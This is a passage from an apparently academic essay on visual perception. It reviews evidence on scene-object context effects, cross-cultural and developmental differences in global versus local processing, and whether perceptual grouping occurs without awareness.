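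The last column suggests that this is mostly interference. An odd object made the background harder to recognize than it was alone, but a fitting object did not make it reliably easier (the difference was between 70 and 68 percent). Objects were easiest to name without a background, perhaps because they had a clear outline against plain white. A scene can therefore make its parts harder to recognize even when they fit, much as the wings of a Müller-Lyer figure make its central line harder to find.

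In a further experiment, another twelve people named both the object and the background. They named about 77 percent of objects and 46 percent of backgrounds correctly, and were again more accurate when the two were consistent. Naming both did not reduce accuracy for objects, but accuracy for backgrounds fell from an average of 62 percent when people named only the background. Since 77 and 46 add up to 123, people must have recognized both levels of the same picture on at least 23 percent of trials.

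Later work supports influence in both directions. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated the advantage for objects on consistent backgrounds. In *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, Brandman and Peelen (2023) used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. They found that objects affect the brain's representation of scenes at about the same time as scenes affect its representation of objects. This timing is hard to explain if the brain must finish processing one level before starting the other.

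### Could people be guessing?

People who glimpse a farm might guess that they saw a pig because farms have pigs. Davenport and Potter counted how often people gave the answer that would have fit the scene when the picture contained something else. They found one such answer in 168 inconsistent trials when people named objects, and six when people named backgrounds. For each one, they subtracted one correct answer from that person's score on consistent trials.

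This correction accounts only for blind guesses. A person might also see a pale blob in an arctic scene and reason that it was probably an igloo. Davenport tested this possibility by separating the object from its background. Sixteen people saw an object against mottled colors for 80 milliseconds and a background for the same time, in either order and half a second apart. They could still have used the background as a clue, but the background made no difference. They named 64 percent of objects when it fit and 63 percent when it did not. When the object was in the scene, sixteen other people named 65 percent of consistent objects and 57 percent of inconsistent ones.

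This is good evidence against deliberate reasoning, but neither a perceptual account nor a guessing account obviously predicts one result of the second experiment. On each trial people saw the complete scene and a picture of mottled colors, and consistency helped only when the scene came first.

Davenport suggests that the bias is part of perception and works like Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. If the odds that an animal shape on a farm is a pig start at 1 to 10, evidence that favors a pig by 90 to 1 raises them to 9 to 1. If the odds of an igloo start at 1 to 1,000, the evidence must favor an igloo by 9,000 to 1 to reach the same level. A short glimpse may be enough for the pig but not for the igloo. Conscious guessing would follow the same arithmetic, so experimenters find it difficult to distinguish from a bias in perception.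 Davenport grants that further work is needed to show that the effect occurs before conscious perception.

A larger study, *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects*, found the opposite effect in two online experiments with 300 people in total. One measured how fast people detected changes, and the other used a discrimination task designed to rule out response bias. In both, people did worse with objects that fit the scene. The paper suggests that the brain may process expected objects less because they produce smaller prediction errors. A scene might help people identify an object while making them less sensitive to its details, which would reconcile the results, but this is only a guess because the tasks differ in other ways too. The direction of the effect matters less for mutual dependence, since a setting that makes an object harder to see still affects how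 people perceive it.

### Scene grammar and anchor objects

Melissa Võ and colleagues propose a level between the object and the place as part of what they call scene grammar. Like a language, a scene has rules about what can appear in it and where. Oehlschlager and Vo (2016) photographed 62 indoor scenes in versions that broke one or both kinds of rule. Ketchup in a bathroom, for example, breaks a rule about what can appear there.

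According to Võ, a scene divides into clusters of objects called phrases. Each phrase has an anchor, usually a large object that stays in one place, and several smaller local objects. In a bathroom, the sink might be the anchor for a toothbrush and a bar of soap. The anchor predicts which local objects are nearby and where they are. It predicts their vertical position better than their horizontal position. For example, a towel might hang on either side of a shower but is unlikely to lie underneath it. This is close to Wiese's idea that a regularity connects several things by predicting them.

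Several experiments support the role of anchors. People who arranged objects in a virtual room tended to place anchors early. When experimenters replaced an anchor with another object, such as a toilet with a washing machine, people searched for other objects less efficiently. Replacing anchors in virtual reality with gray blocks in the same positions also made people's eye and body movements less efficient.

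In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, Turini and Võ (2022) tested whether people's knowledge of objects has all these levels. They chose 45 household objects from five kinds of room. Each room had three phrases, each with one anchor and two local objects. Forty-three people saw gray pictures of the objects three at a time and chose the odd one out. Another forty-three did the same with the objects' German names. Both groups had no time limit and no instructions about what kind of similarity to look for.

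On each trial, the two objects that a person did not choose counted as similar. Each version of the experiment included all 14,190 possible sets of three once, so each pair of objects appeared with each of the other 43. This was important because how similar two objects seem depends on the third. A toothbrush and a towel seem similar next to a saucepan, but perhaps not next to a tube of toothpaste.

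People more often treated two objects as similar if they came from the same room, and more often still if they came from the same phrase within that room. If the coefficients are log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, sharing a room multiplied the odds by about 2.9, sharing a phrase multiplied them by a further 1.3, and the odds were about 1.3 times as high for two anchors or two local objects as for one of each.

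The experimenters had assigned the objects to phrases by common sense, so their own intuitions could have shaped the result. Turini and Võ therefore derived a second set of measures from 3,499 labeled photographs. An algorithm grouped nearby objects into clusters and treated the largest object in each cluster as its anchor. People again judged objects as more similar if they often appeared in the same photograph. The effect of sharing a cluster was small, and its published coefficient and test statistic have opposite signs, so it is weak evidence. How often one object was the anchor of the other had no detectable effect.

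The best evidence for a middle level is thus a modest effect of phrases that the experimenters chose themselves. The evidence for anchors as a separate type is even weaker, because anchors are also larger and harder to move than local objects, so people may have grouped a bed with a refrigerator only because both are big.

### Learned co-occurrence and real hierarchy

People could put toothbrushes with sinks and expect pigs on farms just by learning which objects tend to appear together, without representing any group within a larger group. Turini and Võ addressed part of this objection by including other measures of similarity in their analysis, some from AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognize objects, and others from statistics about which words appear in similar contexts. The effects of room and phrase remained, so they are less likely to come from shared shapes or from how people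 use the words, but the analysis does not rule out learned links between pairs of objects.

Results on groups of objects are more helpful. Davenport (2007) found that people named two foreground objects in a scene more accurately when the objects were related, whether or not they fit the background. An igloo can help people recognize an Eskimo even on a farm, so the background is not the only source of context. Bar and Ullman (1996) found that people also recognize objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects are in their proper positions relative to one another. Relations within a group therefore affect recognition apart from the background, although a list of links between pairs of objects could also explain this if it included their relative positions.

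An experimenter could test whether a scene representation is hierarchical or flat by moving a whole group of objects. In a hierarchical representation of the kitchen, the cup's position depends on the table's, so moving the table should move the cup with it. In a flat representation, each object has its own link to the room, and the viewer would have to update every link separately. *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex* (2026) comes close to this test. It reports that people represent the relation between a scene and an object well enough to predict what will happen when the viewpoint changes, but it does not establish whether that representation is hierarchical or flat.

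Learned co-occurrence is a smaller problem for Wiese than for Metzinger, because the brain could learn Wiese's connecting regularities from experience. Wiese also holds that a group of objects is a weaker whole than a single object. The larger effect of rooms in the odd-one-out task does not contradict this view, because the task measures how people sort objects they know, not how unified a room looks.

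On the first mark of nesting, the evidence that people perceive two levels in a scene is good, but the evidence for a third is weak. The enclosed levels exist in the world, and Turini and Võ's results suggest that people's knowledge reflects at least some of them. But their participants saw isolated objects or read words, and the similar results with words suggest that the task measures general knowledge about rooms.

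The second mark has much better support. Objects and settings affect each other in pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second, and the controls make deliberate guessing an unlikely explanation. A zebra and a living room in the same picture can each make the other harder to recognize, whereas in compound letters the large level mostly influenced the small one. People can often name both an object and its setting after a single glimpse, so the parts also survive, as the third mark requires.

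Replacing a toilet with a washing machine is the more useful case for the fourth mark, because one local change affected how people searched the rest of the room. Replacing a sofa with a zebra also made the room harder to identify, but people's mistakes were often just vague, such as "indoors" for a living room. Neither result shows that the room took on a new organization. An experimenter could test this by replacing the sink in a picture with a desk and asking people which of the remaining objects now seem to belong together.

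## Comparisons across cultures, conditions and species

Navon's participants were students at one university in California. Caparos, Linnell and Blanchette point out, in *The local perceptual bias of a non-remote and educated population*, that Navon did not mention this in his conclusions and implied that the global bias was universal. If nested experience requires global precedence, then everyone who has nested experience should show global precedence, wherever they grew up.

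Comparisons between groups can test whether global precedence is necessary for nested experience and whether it is sufficient. People who lack global precedence but presumably have nested experience would refute the claim that it is necessary. An animal or simple device that showed global precedence without any agreed sign of nested experience would cast doubt on the claim that it is sufficient.

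Each counterexample also depends on an assumption about experience. This assumption is easy to accept for adults who talk about handles, cups and kitchens, but disputable for a baboon.

### Similarity matching among the Himba

The Himba are semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia. They have no written language and no words for shapes such as circles and squares, and they see few pictures. For *Local and global processing*, Davidoff, Fonteneau and Fagot (2008) tested 36 Himba adults who lived more than a day's drive from the nearest Western influence, and 17 English-speaking students in London.

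On each trial, participants saw a compound figure with two others below it. One had the same large shape as the top figure but different elements, and the other had the same elements in a different large shape. Participants pressed a button to choose which looked more like the top figure. An interpreter asked the Himba participants this question.

The first 36 trials used circles, squares and crosses about 2 degrees of visual angle across, each made of eight or nine elements. The next 40 used figures about 6 degrees across, each made of twenty elements. Half of these had the outline of a cow, because the experimenters hoped herders would find it more meaningful than a square.

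The English speakers chose the figure with the same large shape 86 percent of the time, and the Himba did so 23 percent of the time. Both groups made more global choices with the denser figures, but the gap between the groups did not change reliably.

The drawings alone cannot explain this gap, because the English speakers saw the same figures and still chose the large shape. The figures were also smaller than the sizes at which the global advantage faded in earlier studies. Their elements may have been prominent for everyone, though, since eight or nine is close to the number at which Kimchi and Palmer's participants stopped treating elements as parts and began treating them as texture.

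Familiarity is harder to rule out. English speakers have known circles and squares since nursery school, which might make a large square stand out to them. The cows should have reduced this problem, but Davidoff and colleagues concede that the Himba may not have recognized them as cows.

### Preference and ability

The matching task has no wrong answers, so someone who picks the figure with the same small crosses may have seen the large circle but thought it less important. Davidoff and colleagues therefore gave another sixteen Himba a version in which one figure matched the target at a single level and the other did not match it at all. Guessing would have given 50 percent correct. The participants chose the matching figure on 71.5 percent of trials when it shared the large shape and on 76.8 percent when it shared the small elements, a difference that was not reliable.

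These scores are far from perfect, but they show that the Himba could use the large shape when nothing competed with it. If they couldn't perceive it, they would perform more like some patients with brain damage, who draw only the small figures.

A second experiment, which used faces, gave clearer evidence. The 36 Himba from the matching task and 24 Western participants saw a normal face next to a "Thatcherized" one, in which the eyes and mouth are turned upside down, and had to pick the normal one. The altered face looks grotesque when the picture is upright but almost normal when the picture is upside down. This suggests people relate the features of an upright face to one another.

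With upright faces, the Himba and the Westerners did equally well, with an overall accuracy of 97.5 percent. With upside-down faces, the Westerners were right 76.5 percent of the time and the Himba 47.9 percent, which is about chance. Turning the faces upside down therefore lowered the Himba's accuracy more than the Westerners', although it should have lowered it less if the Himba had judged each feature separately.

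Attention might explain the Himba's preference for small elements. De Fockert, Caparos and colleagues (2011), in *Reduced Distractibility in a Remote Culture*, argue that this local bias rests on an unusual ability to ignore distracting items. *Do Local and Global Perceptual Biases Tell Us Anything About Local and Global Selective Attention?* found that the Himba did better than British people at selecting both the local and the global level. If a local bias meant a weaker ability to attend to the large shape, small elements should have distracted the Himba more than the British when they had to attend to that shape.

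The Himba results refute the claim that nested experience requires a *preference* for the global level. They are weaker evidence about precedence, because the matching task does not measure how quickly people perceive either level. Schweigkofler and colleagues found that scores on a similarity task did not correlate with scores on a speeded letter task, so a Himba adult who prefers the small elements might still identify a large shape faster than the small ones.

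A better counterexample comes from people who normally show a global advantage. Yovel and colleagues removed that advantage by building the same large letters from fewer, larger component letters. Their participants' experience presumably did not stop being nested whenever they saw the redrawn letters.

Studies of children raise a similar problem. *Children's spatial analysis of hierarchical patterns* (2023) reports that three-year-olds mostly match figures by their elements, and that a preference for the large shape appears at 5 and then strengthens. Yet Davidoff and colleagues cite several studies that found global precedence in infants of 3 and 4 months, and they call the contradiction unresolved. The methods differ, so the contradiction may not be real. But if it is, it would be odd if children had nested experience at 3 months, lost it by age 3 and regained it at 5.

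### Urban contact and schooling

A 2012 study led by Serge Caparos compared Himba who lived in traditional settlements with Himba who had moved to Opuwo, the only permanent town in their region. Jarrett reports in *Do urban environments trigger a mindset that's focused on the bigger picture* (2011) that the townspeople made more global choices and that even two visits to Opuwo raised the number by ten percent. People in Britain and Japan made more global choices than either group of Himba.

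Caparos and colleagues later gave a short version of the task to 261 Rwandans. All of them could read, and most had access to electricity, phones and public transport. The table shows how often people in the three studies chose the figure with the same large shape.

| Study | Group | Global choices |
|---|---|---|
| Davidoff and colleagues, 2008 | English speakers in London | 86% |
| | Remote Himba | 23% |
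| Caparos's 2012 study | British | 78% |
| | Himba living in Opuwo | 33% |
| | Traditional Himba | 15% |
| Rwandan study | Capital city | 29% |
| | Small towns | 34% |
| | Rural villages | 15% |

The Rwandans made 26 percent global choices on average overall, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. With that average, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 25 points if nobody had made more than 50 percent global choices. Some Rwandans must therefore have made mostly global choices, although the group as a whole had a local bias.

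The cause of these differences is uncertain. Davidoff and colleagues suggested that literacy may encourage a global bias, or that the Himba may attend to detail because they are used to telling their animals apart by their markings. The Rwandan results count against literacy as a full explanation, since everyone in the sample could read and better readers did not make reliably more global choices. People with secondary education made more global choices than people with only primary schooling (30 percent versus 16 percent), but schooling, reading and place of residence together explained only about 6 percent of the variance.

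Caparos's group proposed in 2012 that the visual clutter of towns changes what people attend to. If so, people in Kigali, which has more than a million inhabitants, should have made more global choices than people in a small town, but they did not. Caparos and colleagues suggest that Kigali may be less cluttered than Western cities, but they did not measure clutter. In *The influence of culture, urbanisation, education and gender on local-global perceptual bias*, Spray (2018) compared Namibian, Roma and British groups and found that educated women in cities sometimes had a local bias too, so neither city life nor education is enough to produce a global bias.

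### East Asian observers and ambiguous figures

Participants in the Himba and Rwandan studies judged similarity, whereas *Asia has the global advantage* (2010) used a standard attention research method with compound letters. East Asians showed a strong global advantage relative to Caucasians. Second-generation Asian-Australians showed it less strongly than recent immigrants, which suggests that experience plays some part.

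Psychologists have often explained such differences by collectivism, reasoning that people in interdependent societies pay more attention to context. The Himba don't fit this explanation well, because their society is highly collectivist but their bias is strongly local. The differences between East Asians and Westerners may also depend on the task. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, a team that included Michael Frank found no strong difference between Chinese and American participants in the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which the circles around a central circle change its apparent size. But when the participants described a picture they had just seen, the Chinese said more about the background and the Americans more about the objects in front.

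The size of the global advantage is a poor guide to how nested someone's experience is. Whatever the cause, recent immigrants from East Asia show a larger advantage than their Australian-born children, but nothing else suggests that the immigrants' experience is more deeply nested.

Studies of ambiguous figures ask people what they see. The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern that people can see as either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 percent of American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 percent of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) reports that 81 percent of the Americans and Britons saw only rectangles, so about 16 percent must have seen the rectangles first and the circles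 later.

This difference is very large, but it is not a difference between global and local perception, because rectangles and circles are both wholes formed by grouping lines, and neither contains the other. The result suggests that people from different places can group the same lines into different wholes. It is not evidence that either group sees fewer levels.

*Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* extends the finding to other displays, including some Gestalt shapes that many researchers had assumed everyone sees the same way. Rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to British and American participants, and the reverse also happened. If these results hold up, the Gestalt principles may be less universal than textbook demonstrations suggest.

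Both papers, which are preprints, suggest that the surroundings people grow up in, such as buildings full of right angles, shape what they see, but a difference between groups does not establish this. Psychologists drew a similar conclusion in the 1960s about the Müller-Lyer illusion, the one with wings at the ends of a line. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD*, dispute that conclusion and extend many of their objections to other illusions, including the Ebbinghaus. Two of their reasons, as described in Scientific American, are that the Müller-Lyer illusion works with curved lines or dots and that children blind from birth are susceptible to it soon after surgery gives them sight.

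### Autism and dyslexia

In an influential 1989 theory of autism, Uta Frith proposed that autistic people have difficulty integrating details into a coherent whole. On a strong reading, their experience would have fewer or weaker levels. Some findings fit the theory. For example, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues found that autistic participants with a stronger local bias on compound figures also took longer to tell faces apart.

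The evidence on local bias in autism is mixed, as Davidoff and colleagues note. Laurent Mottron and colleagues tested autistic adolescents with several methods and found that they oriented toward local details but processed the global level normally. Other researchers found no deficit with faces. A preference for details is therefore compatible with an intact ability to perceive wholes. This is also true of the Himba, who had a larger local bias than the one reported for autistic children but had no trouble with upright faces. A local bias on compound figures does not show that someone's experience lacks larger wholes.

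Researchers disagree about whether people with dyslexia have a local bias at all. Franceschini and colleagues reported in 2017 that people with dyslexia perceive the local level before the global one. Two conference abstracts, which give less detail than full papers, report the opposite. Hung, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Impaired local perception for visual word forms in developmental dyslexia*, tested eighteen Mandarin speakers with dyslexia and sixteen without, all aged 12 to 17. Participants saw a compound figure on each side of the screen and judged whether the large figures, or the small ones, were identical. Some figures were geometric shapes made of smaller shapes, and others were Chinese characters made of smaller characters.

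Participants with and without dyslexia were more accurate with the large figures. Those with dyslexia did worse than the others with the small figures, especially when these were characters. Their difficulty was therefore at the local level, where a local-first account would predict an advantage. According to the abstract, nearby items may have interfered with each small figure, an effect known as crowding.

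Hung, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Global Precedence Persists in Dyslexia*, also tested adults who could not read Chinese. These adults performed much like the adolescents without dyslexia, even when the stimuli were Chinese characters, so the global advantage did not depend on knowing what the characters meant. The two abstracts describe the same tasks and age range, and the studies may share participants, so they should probably not count as independent tests.

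In the adolescents with and without dyslexia, a mismatch between large and small geometric shapes reduced accuracy at judging either level. With characters, only the large figures interfered with judgments of the small ones. Both groups showed an advantage for the large figures with both materials.

### Baboons and simple mechanisms

Comparisons with animals might test whether precedence is sufficient. In 1997, Joël Fagot and Christine Deruelle tested humans and baboons with compound figures. The humans showed a global advantage, while the baboons, according to Davidoff and colleagues, had a strong local bias. Baboons do not necessarily process faces this way, so their bias, like that of the Himba, may be specific to figures made of separate elements.

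We cannot tell from baboons' local bias whether nested experience requires global precedence, because we would first need to know whether baboons have nested experience. If they do, they are another case of it without a global bias. If they do not, their local bias is what we would expect if global precedence were necessary for nested experience.

The Müller-Lyer illusion raises the same difficulty for mutual dependence between levels. Scientific American reports that birds, fish, reptiles and insects seem to be susceptible to it. If so, the wings affect how these animals respond to the line, much as they made the line harder for people to find in Rensink and Enns's search experiment. But few people would take an insect's susceptibility to the illusion as proof that its experience is made of nested wholes.

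The case against sufficiency does not depend on any assumptions about animals. Suppose a simple device has two channels. The coarse channel blurs the image and identifies the large letter in 120 milliseconds. The fine channel examines one small patch and identifies the letter there in 200 milliseconds. Pressing a key takes another 300 milliseconds. The device therefore responds to a large letter after 420 milliseconds and to a small one after 500, a global advantage of 80 milliseconds.

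Suppose that the coarse channel starts to prepare a key press as soon as it produces an answer, and that canceling a wrong key press takes 60 milliseconds. When the letters conflict, the device takes 560 milliseconds to identify the small letter but still only 420 to identify the large one. It therefore shows global-to-local interference but no local-to-global interference, as Navon's students did.

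Yet the device doesn't represent the small letters as lying within the large one. It would give the same answers just as quickly if the coarse channel received one picture and the fine channel another. Swapping the channels' speeds would produce a local advantage instead, without changing whether the device represents one level as part of the other. To find out whether a perceiver represents that relation, an experimenter has to test it directly, for instance by asking which of several small letters belong to the large one.

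## Grouping with and without awareness: from perceptual organization to experience

Unlike the two-channel device, people represent parts within wholes, but some of these representations may never become conscious. Suppose a column of dots makes someone respond faster to vertical lines, and the effect is the same whether or not she sees the column. Her faster response would then not be evidence that she experienced a column.

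To find out whether grouping happens without awareness, experimenters have to hide a display, check that people did not see it, and measure whether its organization affected them anyway.

### How to hide a display

In inattention experiments, people concentrate on one task while an unexpected pattern appears nearby, and the experimenter then asks what they saw. Someone who cannot answer may have experienced the pattern and forgotten it within a second. The question also makes people look for the pattern in later trials, so each person may provide only one useful trial.

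In masking, a meaningless pattern follows the display or, in sandwich masking, comes before and after it. The display has to be very short, often about 40 milliseconds, so if it has no effect, the visual system may have had too little time to process it.

Continuous flash suppression allows longer exposures. One eye sees a colorful pattern that changes about ten times a second, which can keep a still image in the other eye invisible for most of a second, but may also stop the brain from processing the image at an early stage.

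Experimenters also disagree about how to establish that a display was invisible. In an objective test, people guess what the display was, and it counts as invisible only if their sensitivity, *d*′, is zero. In a subjective test, they rate how clearly they saw it. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme points out in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) that people often rate displays as unseen although their *d*′ is above zero. They may have had a faint impression they did not think worth reporting, or used information that was not conscious. The objective test avoids this ambiguity, but people often take it in a separate block of trials, and then it cannot show whether they saw the display on a particular trial.

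### Grouping without attention

In the 1990s, Arien Mack, Irvin Rock and colleagues asked people which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. After a few trials, an unexpected pattern appeared along with the cross. According to *Grouping does not require attention*, people failed to report even salient grouping patterns when their attention was elsewhere. Nearly three quarters of people missed the unexpected object even when it appeared where they were looking and the cross was off to one side. These results suggested that the visual system does not group unattended elements.

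Moore and Egeth (1997), in *Perception without attention*, measured grouping indirectly. Their participants judged which of two horizontal lines was longer against a background of dots. On some trials the dots, if grouped, formed the converging lines of the Ponzo illusion, which make one of two equal lines look longer, or the wings of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which have the same effect. The participants could not accurately report these patterns, yet both illusions affected their judgments. Ungrouped dots should not produce either illusion, so the participants' visual systems had presumably grouped them.

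The finding has held up well. *Grouping does not require attention* removed a confound in the original design and obtained the same result with the Müller-Lyer illusion. In *Processing without noticing in inattentional blindness*, Wood and Simons (2019) repeated two classic experiments in preregistered online studies with 260 and 448 people. They again found that unnoticed grouping influenced line judgments, but they did not replicate Mack and Rock's report that people who fail to notice a word are more likely to use it later when asked to complete a word from its first letters.

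Further evidence comes from patients who overlook things on one side of space after brain damage. *Perceptual grouping and attention* cites several studies in which these patients processed an item on the neglected side better when it formed a group with an item on the other side. If grouping affects whether an item enters awareness, at least some grouping must happen before awareness.

But Moore and Egeth's result does not show that their participants had no experience of the pattern. Moore and Egeth suggest that people group the dots without attention but may not store the pattern in memory. The participants might have briefly seen converging lines and then been unable to report them, just as most of Navon's students may have seen the small letters and forgotten them.

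### Hidden rows and columns

Masking and flash suppression reduce the problem of memory, because people expect a hidden display and rate it on every trial. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) used both methods with the same displays in *Can perceptual grouping unfold in the absence of awareness?* The prime was a grid of dots that formed rows or columns, either because light and dark dots alternated or because short bars connected the dots. Vertical or horizontal lines then appeared, and people pressed a key to report their direction. They then rated how clearly they had seen the prime, from 0 ("I saw nothing") to 3 ("I clearly saw a pattern of circles").

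The prime lasted 40 milliseconds under sandwich masking, between masks of 100 and 60 milliseconds, and 200 to 800 milliseconds under flash suppression. After exclusions, each of the four experiments had 17 to 20 students. They rated the prime 0 on 53 to 67 percent of trials. The table shows how much faster they responded when the lines ran in the same direction as the prime's rows or columns.

| Grouping and method | Prime rated 0 | Prime rated 2 or 3 |
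|---|---|---|
| Similarity, flash suppression | No reliable effect | 19 ms |
| Connectedness, flash suppression | No reliable effect | 45 ms |
| Similarity, sandwich masking | 19 ms | 28 ms |
| Connectedness, sandwich masking | 21 ms | 25 ms (borderline) |

For invisible primes, the priming effect averaged 20.6 milliseconds under masking and 0.4 milliseconds under flash suppression, a highly reliable difference. Under masking, the effect was not reliably larger when people saw the prime. Kimchi and colleagues conclude that these kinds of grouping can occur without awareness and do not benefit from it.

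Using only flash suppression would have led to the opposite conclusion. Kimchi and colleagues explain the difference by citing neural evidence that images hidden by flash suppression produce activity only in early visual areas. If grouping takes place in later areas, or depends on feedback from them, flash suppression prevents grouping as well as awareness. Masking seems to interfere at a later stage. The two methods also differed in a study of faces, in which happy and angry faces both primed responses under masking, but only angry faces did under flash suppression.

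The findings also depend on how the effect is measured. A Kanizsa triangle is an illusory triangle that people see between three disks with wedges cut out of them. One group found that people had to be aware of the disks for the illusory contours to form. Another timed how long hidden figures took to break through flash suppression, and found that the triangle emerged sooner than the same disks rotated at random. Later work found no evidence that the visual system constructs the triangle during suppression.

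The masking result is good evidence that people process something about the hidden rows and columns, but weaker evidence that they group the dots. The bars that connected the dots were vertical or horizontal, and alternating light and dark columns become vertical stripes when blurred. A mechanism that detects only orientation could therefore speed up the response to vertical lines without representing which dots belong together.

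### Hidden shapes made of smaller shapes

Compound figures allow a stricter test because an experimenter can measure the effects of the large shape and its elements separately. Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo tried this in 2004 with compound letters hidden by a competing image in the other eye. According to *The role of visual awareness in processing of global structure* (Sabary, Devyatko and Kimchi, 2020), only the large letter helped people identify a later one, and only when they attended to the global level or the task biased them towards it. Attention may therefore have produced the effect. Koivisto and Revonsuo also tested visibility in a separate block, where some people seem to have scored above chance.

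Other experiments gave conflicting results. Jimenez and colleagues found priming by a hidden square or diamond when the mask appeared 53 milliseconds after the start of the prime, but not when it appeared after 27. Schwarzkopf and Rees used flicker to hide shapes made of dots or small striped patches. They found no priming once they had ruled out effects of stimulating the same part of the retina twice.

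Sabary and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by asking for a visibility rating on every trial and making the later figure smaller than the prime. In the first experiment, thirty-five students saw a masked prime for 40 milliseconds, either a diamond made of twelve small stars or a square made of twelve small triangles. In one block, they judged whether a set of circles formed a square or a diamond, which tested for priming by the large shape. In the other, they judged whether the elements of a large circle were stars or triangles. A second experiment, with thirty-two people, used primes made of four larger elements.

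| Prime and level | Prime rated 0 | Prime rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve elements, large shape | No reliable effect | 23 ms |
| Twelve elements, small shapes | 20 ms | No reliable effect |
| Four elements, large shape | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Four elements, small shapes | 25 ms | 52 ms |

With visible primes, the results fit Kimchi's earlier primed-matching experiments at short durations. With invisible primes, only the elements had an effect, however many there were. Sabary and colleagues conclude that the visual system can represent the elements without awareness, but that building a large shape from them can require awareness.

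They consider the objection that people may have rated the prime 0 when they missed the large shape but still saw some of the elements. They reply that the masks consisted of short lines, which should have hidden the elements more effectively than the large shape. The instructions were also to count any shape, small or large. People used the lowest rating about equally often in both blocks, although only one block directed attention to the large shape.

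The ratings raise a more serious doubt about how often people really saw the primes they rated 2 or 3. Some trials contained no prime. In the first experiment, people gave the lowest rating on 56 percent of these trials and 52 percent of trials with a prime, and the highest rating on 8 and 10 percent respectively. Overall, then, ratings were hardly different with and without a prime. People therefore had little ability to detect the prime, which is reassuring about the trials rated 0. The pattern of priming changed reliably with the ratings, so they must have tracked something, but it may not have been a clear experience of a square.

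People seem able to group parts into some large shapes without awareness. In *Perceptual organization of line configurations*, Devyatko, Sabary and Kimchi (2019) used figures made of separate lines, which people group by closure and symmetry and sometimes by collinearity. Under sandwich masking, the configuration affected responses even when people reported seeing nothing, although awareness seemed to strengthen the effect. Under flash suppression, invisible figures had no reliable effect.

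Sabary and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating clustering, which determines which elements belong together, from shape formation, which determines what shape they make. Clustering can happen without awareness. So can simple shape formation, as when aligned lines nearly trace the outline, but a square made of twelve closed triangles may be too complex. This is plausible, but it explains the results after the fact. It would be more convincing if a study ranked shapes by complexity in advance and found that the more complex ones needed awareness.

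The results also count against reverse hierarchy theory, which holds that the visual system assembles the large shape before people become aware of it. If so, a hidden diamond should have primed responses, at least when it was made of many small stars.

### Lamme's claim about perceptual organization

Contrary to Kimchi and colleagues, Lamme argues that perceptual organization marks the step from unconscious to conscious vision. He asks which visual functions still work when a display is fully invisible, when people say they did not see it although a test can detect some sensitivity to it, when they miss it because their attention is elsewhere, and when they attend to it and see it.

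The brain still processes simple features such as orientation and color, and still sorts stimuli into categories, when a display is fully invisible. A cell can respond to a face that the person doesn't see. Lamme attributes this to a rapid sweep of signals from the eye up through the visual areas, but argues that perceptual organization needs signals that return from later areas to earlier ones. One of his examples is a square that stands out from its background only because its short lines are tilted differently. Masking leaves the brain's response to the tilt of the lines intact, but removes the signal that separates the square from the background.

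Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues compared inattention with masking in a 2017 experiment on Kanizsa figures. Masking disrupted the neural signals of integration, but those signals remained when people missed the figure because they were still occupied with an earlier target. Lamme infers that unattended displays are already fully organized and potentially visible, and that attention adds only access, memory and report.

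If Lamme is right, organization is much better evidence of experience than a fast response. His view also fits Metzinger's idea well, because experiencing a face whose color, shape and movement belong together involves a nested whole, while merely sorting an image into the category "face" does not.

Sabary and colleagues' main result supports Lamme, since the hidden elements affected people and the hidden large shape did not. The effect of the hidden rows and columns is a problem for him, but he could reply that orientation detectors explain it without any grouping. The effect of the hidden line configurations is harder to explain that way, because a diamond and an X contain lines of the same orientations. The conference abstract *Unconscious Perception of Continuity During Visual Suppression* reports another case that is difficult for Lamme. Masking or a magnetic pulse to early visual cortex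 hid a target, but people still identified the direction of its continuous elements more often than chance when they said they were unaware of the target.

Lamme could answer that a stimulus is not invisible by the objective standard if people perform above chance. That is fair, but his own evidence does not always meet that standard either. He could also treat aligned lines as a simple grouping that the first sweep of signals can handle. To keep the claim testable, he would have to say beforehand which groupings are simple enough.

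The inattention experiments do not settle the dispute. If unattended displays are conscious, then Moore and Egeth's participants experienced the converging dots but failed to report them, as Lamme would expect. If consciousness requires access, as in global workspace theory, then the participants grouped the dots without experiencing them, and organization is not sufficient for consciousness. Participants would make the same mistakes about the lines and give the same inaccurate reports under either interpretation. Lamme describes the debate about attention as an apparent stalemate.

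The evidence better fits the narrower claim that awareness may be necessary for organizing many separate shapes into a larger one, but probably not for all grouping. Even this conclusion is provisional, because most of the evidence about hidden compound figures and line configurations comes from one research group in Haifa.

### Premises that could link performance to experience

Some behavioral signs of nesting occur when people report no corresponding experience, so inferring nested experience from performance requires a further premise.

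One option is to require that reports match performance. If someone reports seeing columns in a dot lattice, and the lattice also speeds her response to vertical lines, a conscious percept of columns easily explains both facts. This approach needs detailed reports on the same trials as the responses, some correction for mistakes, and a reason to think that both come from the same representation. For nested experience, the reports would also have to cover both levels and the relation between them. On Sabary and colleagues' scale, people rated only how clearly they saw a shape, so a rating of 3 does not mean that someone saw stars *within* a diamond. The approach is also of little use for infants and baboons, which cannot give such reports.

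Another option is to look for effects that disappear when awareness does. If an effect occurs only when people see the display, and the display itself stays the same, the effect depends on awareness or on something closely connected with it. The experimenter needs a method that removes awareness without stopping earlier processing, which flash suppression does not seem to do. Results from several methods with different weaknesses should agree before anyone concludes that awareness is necessary.

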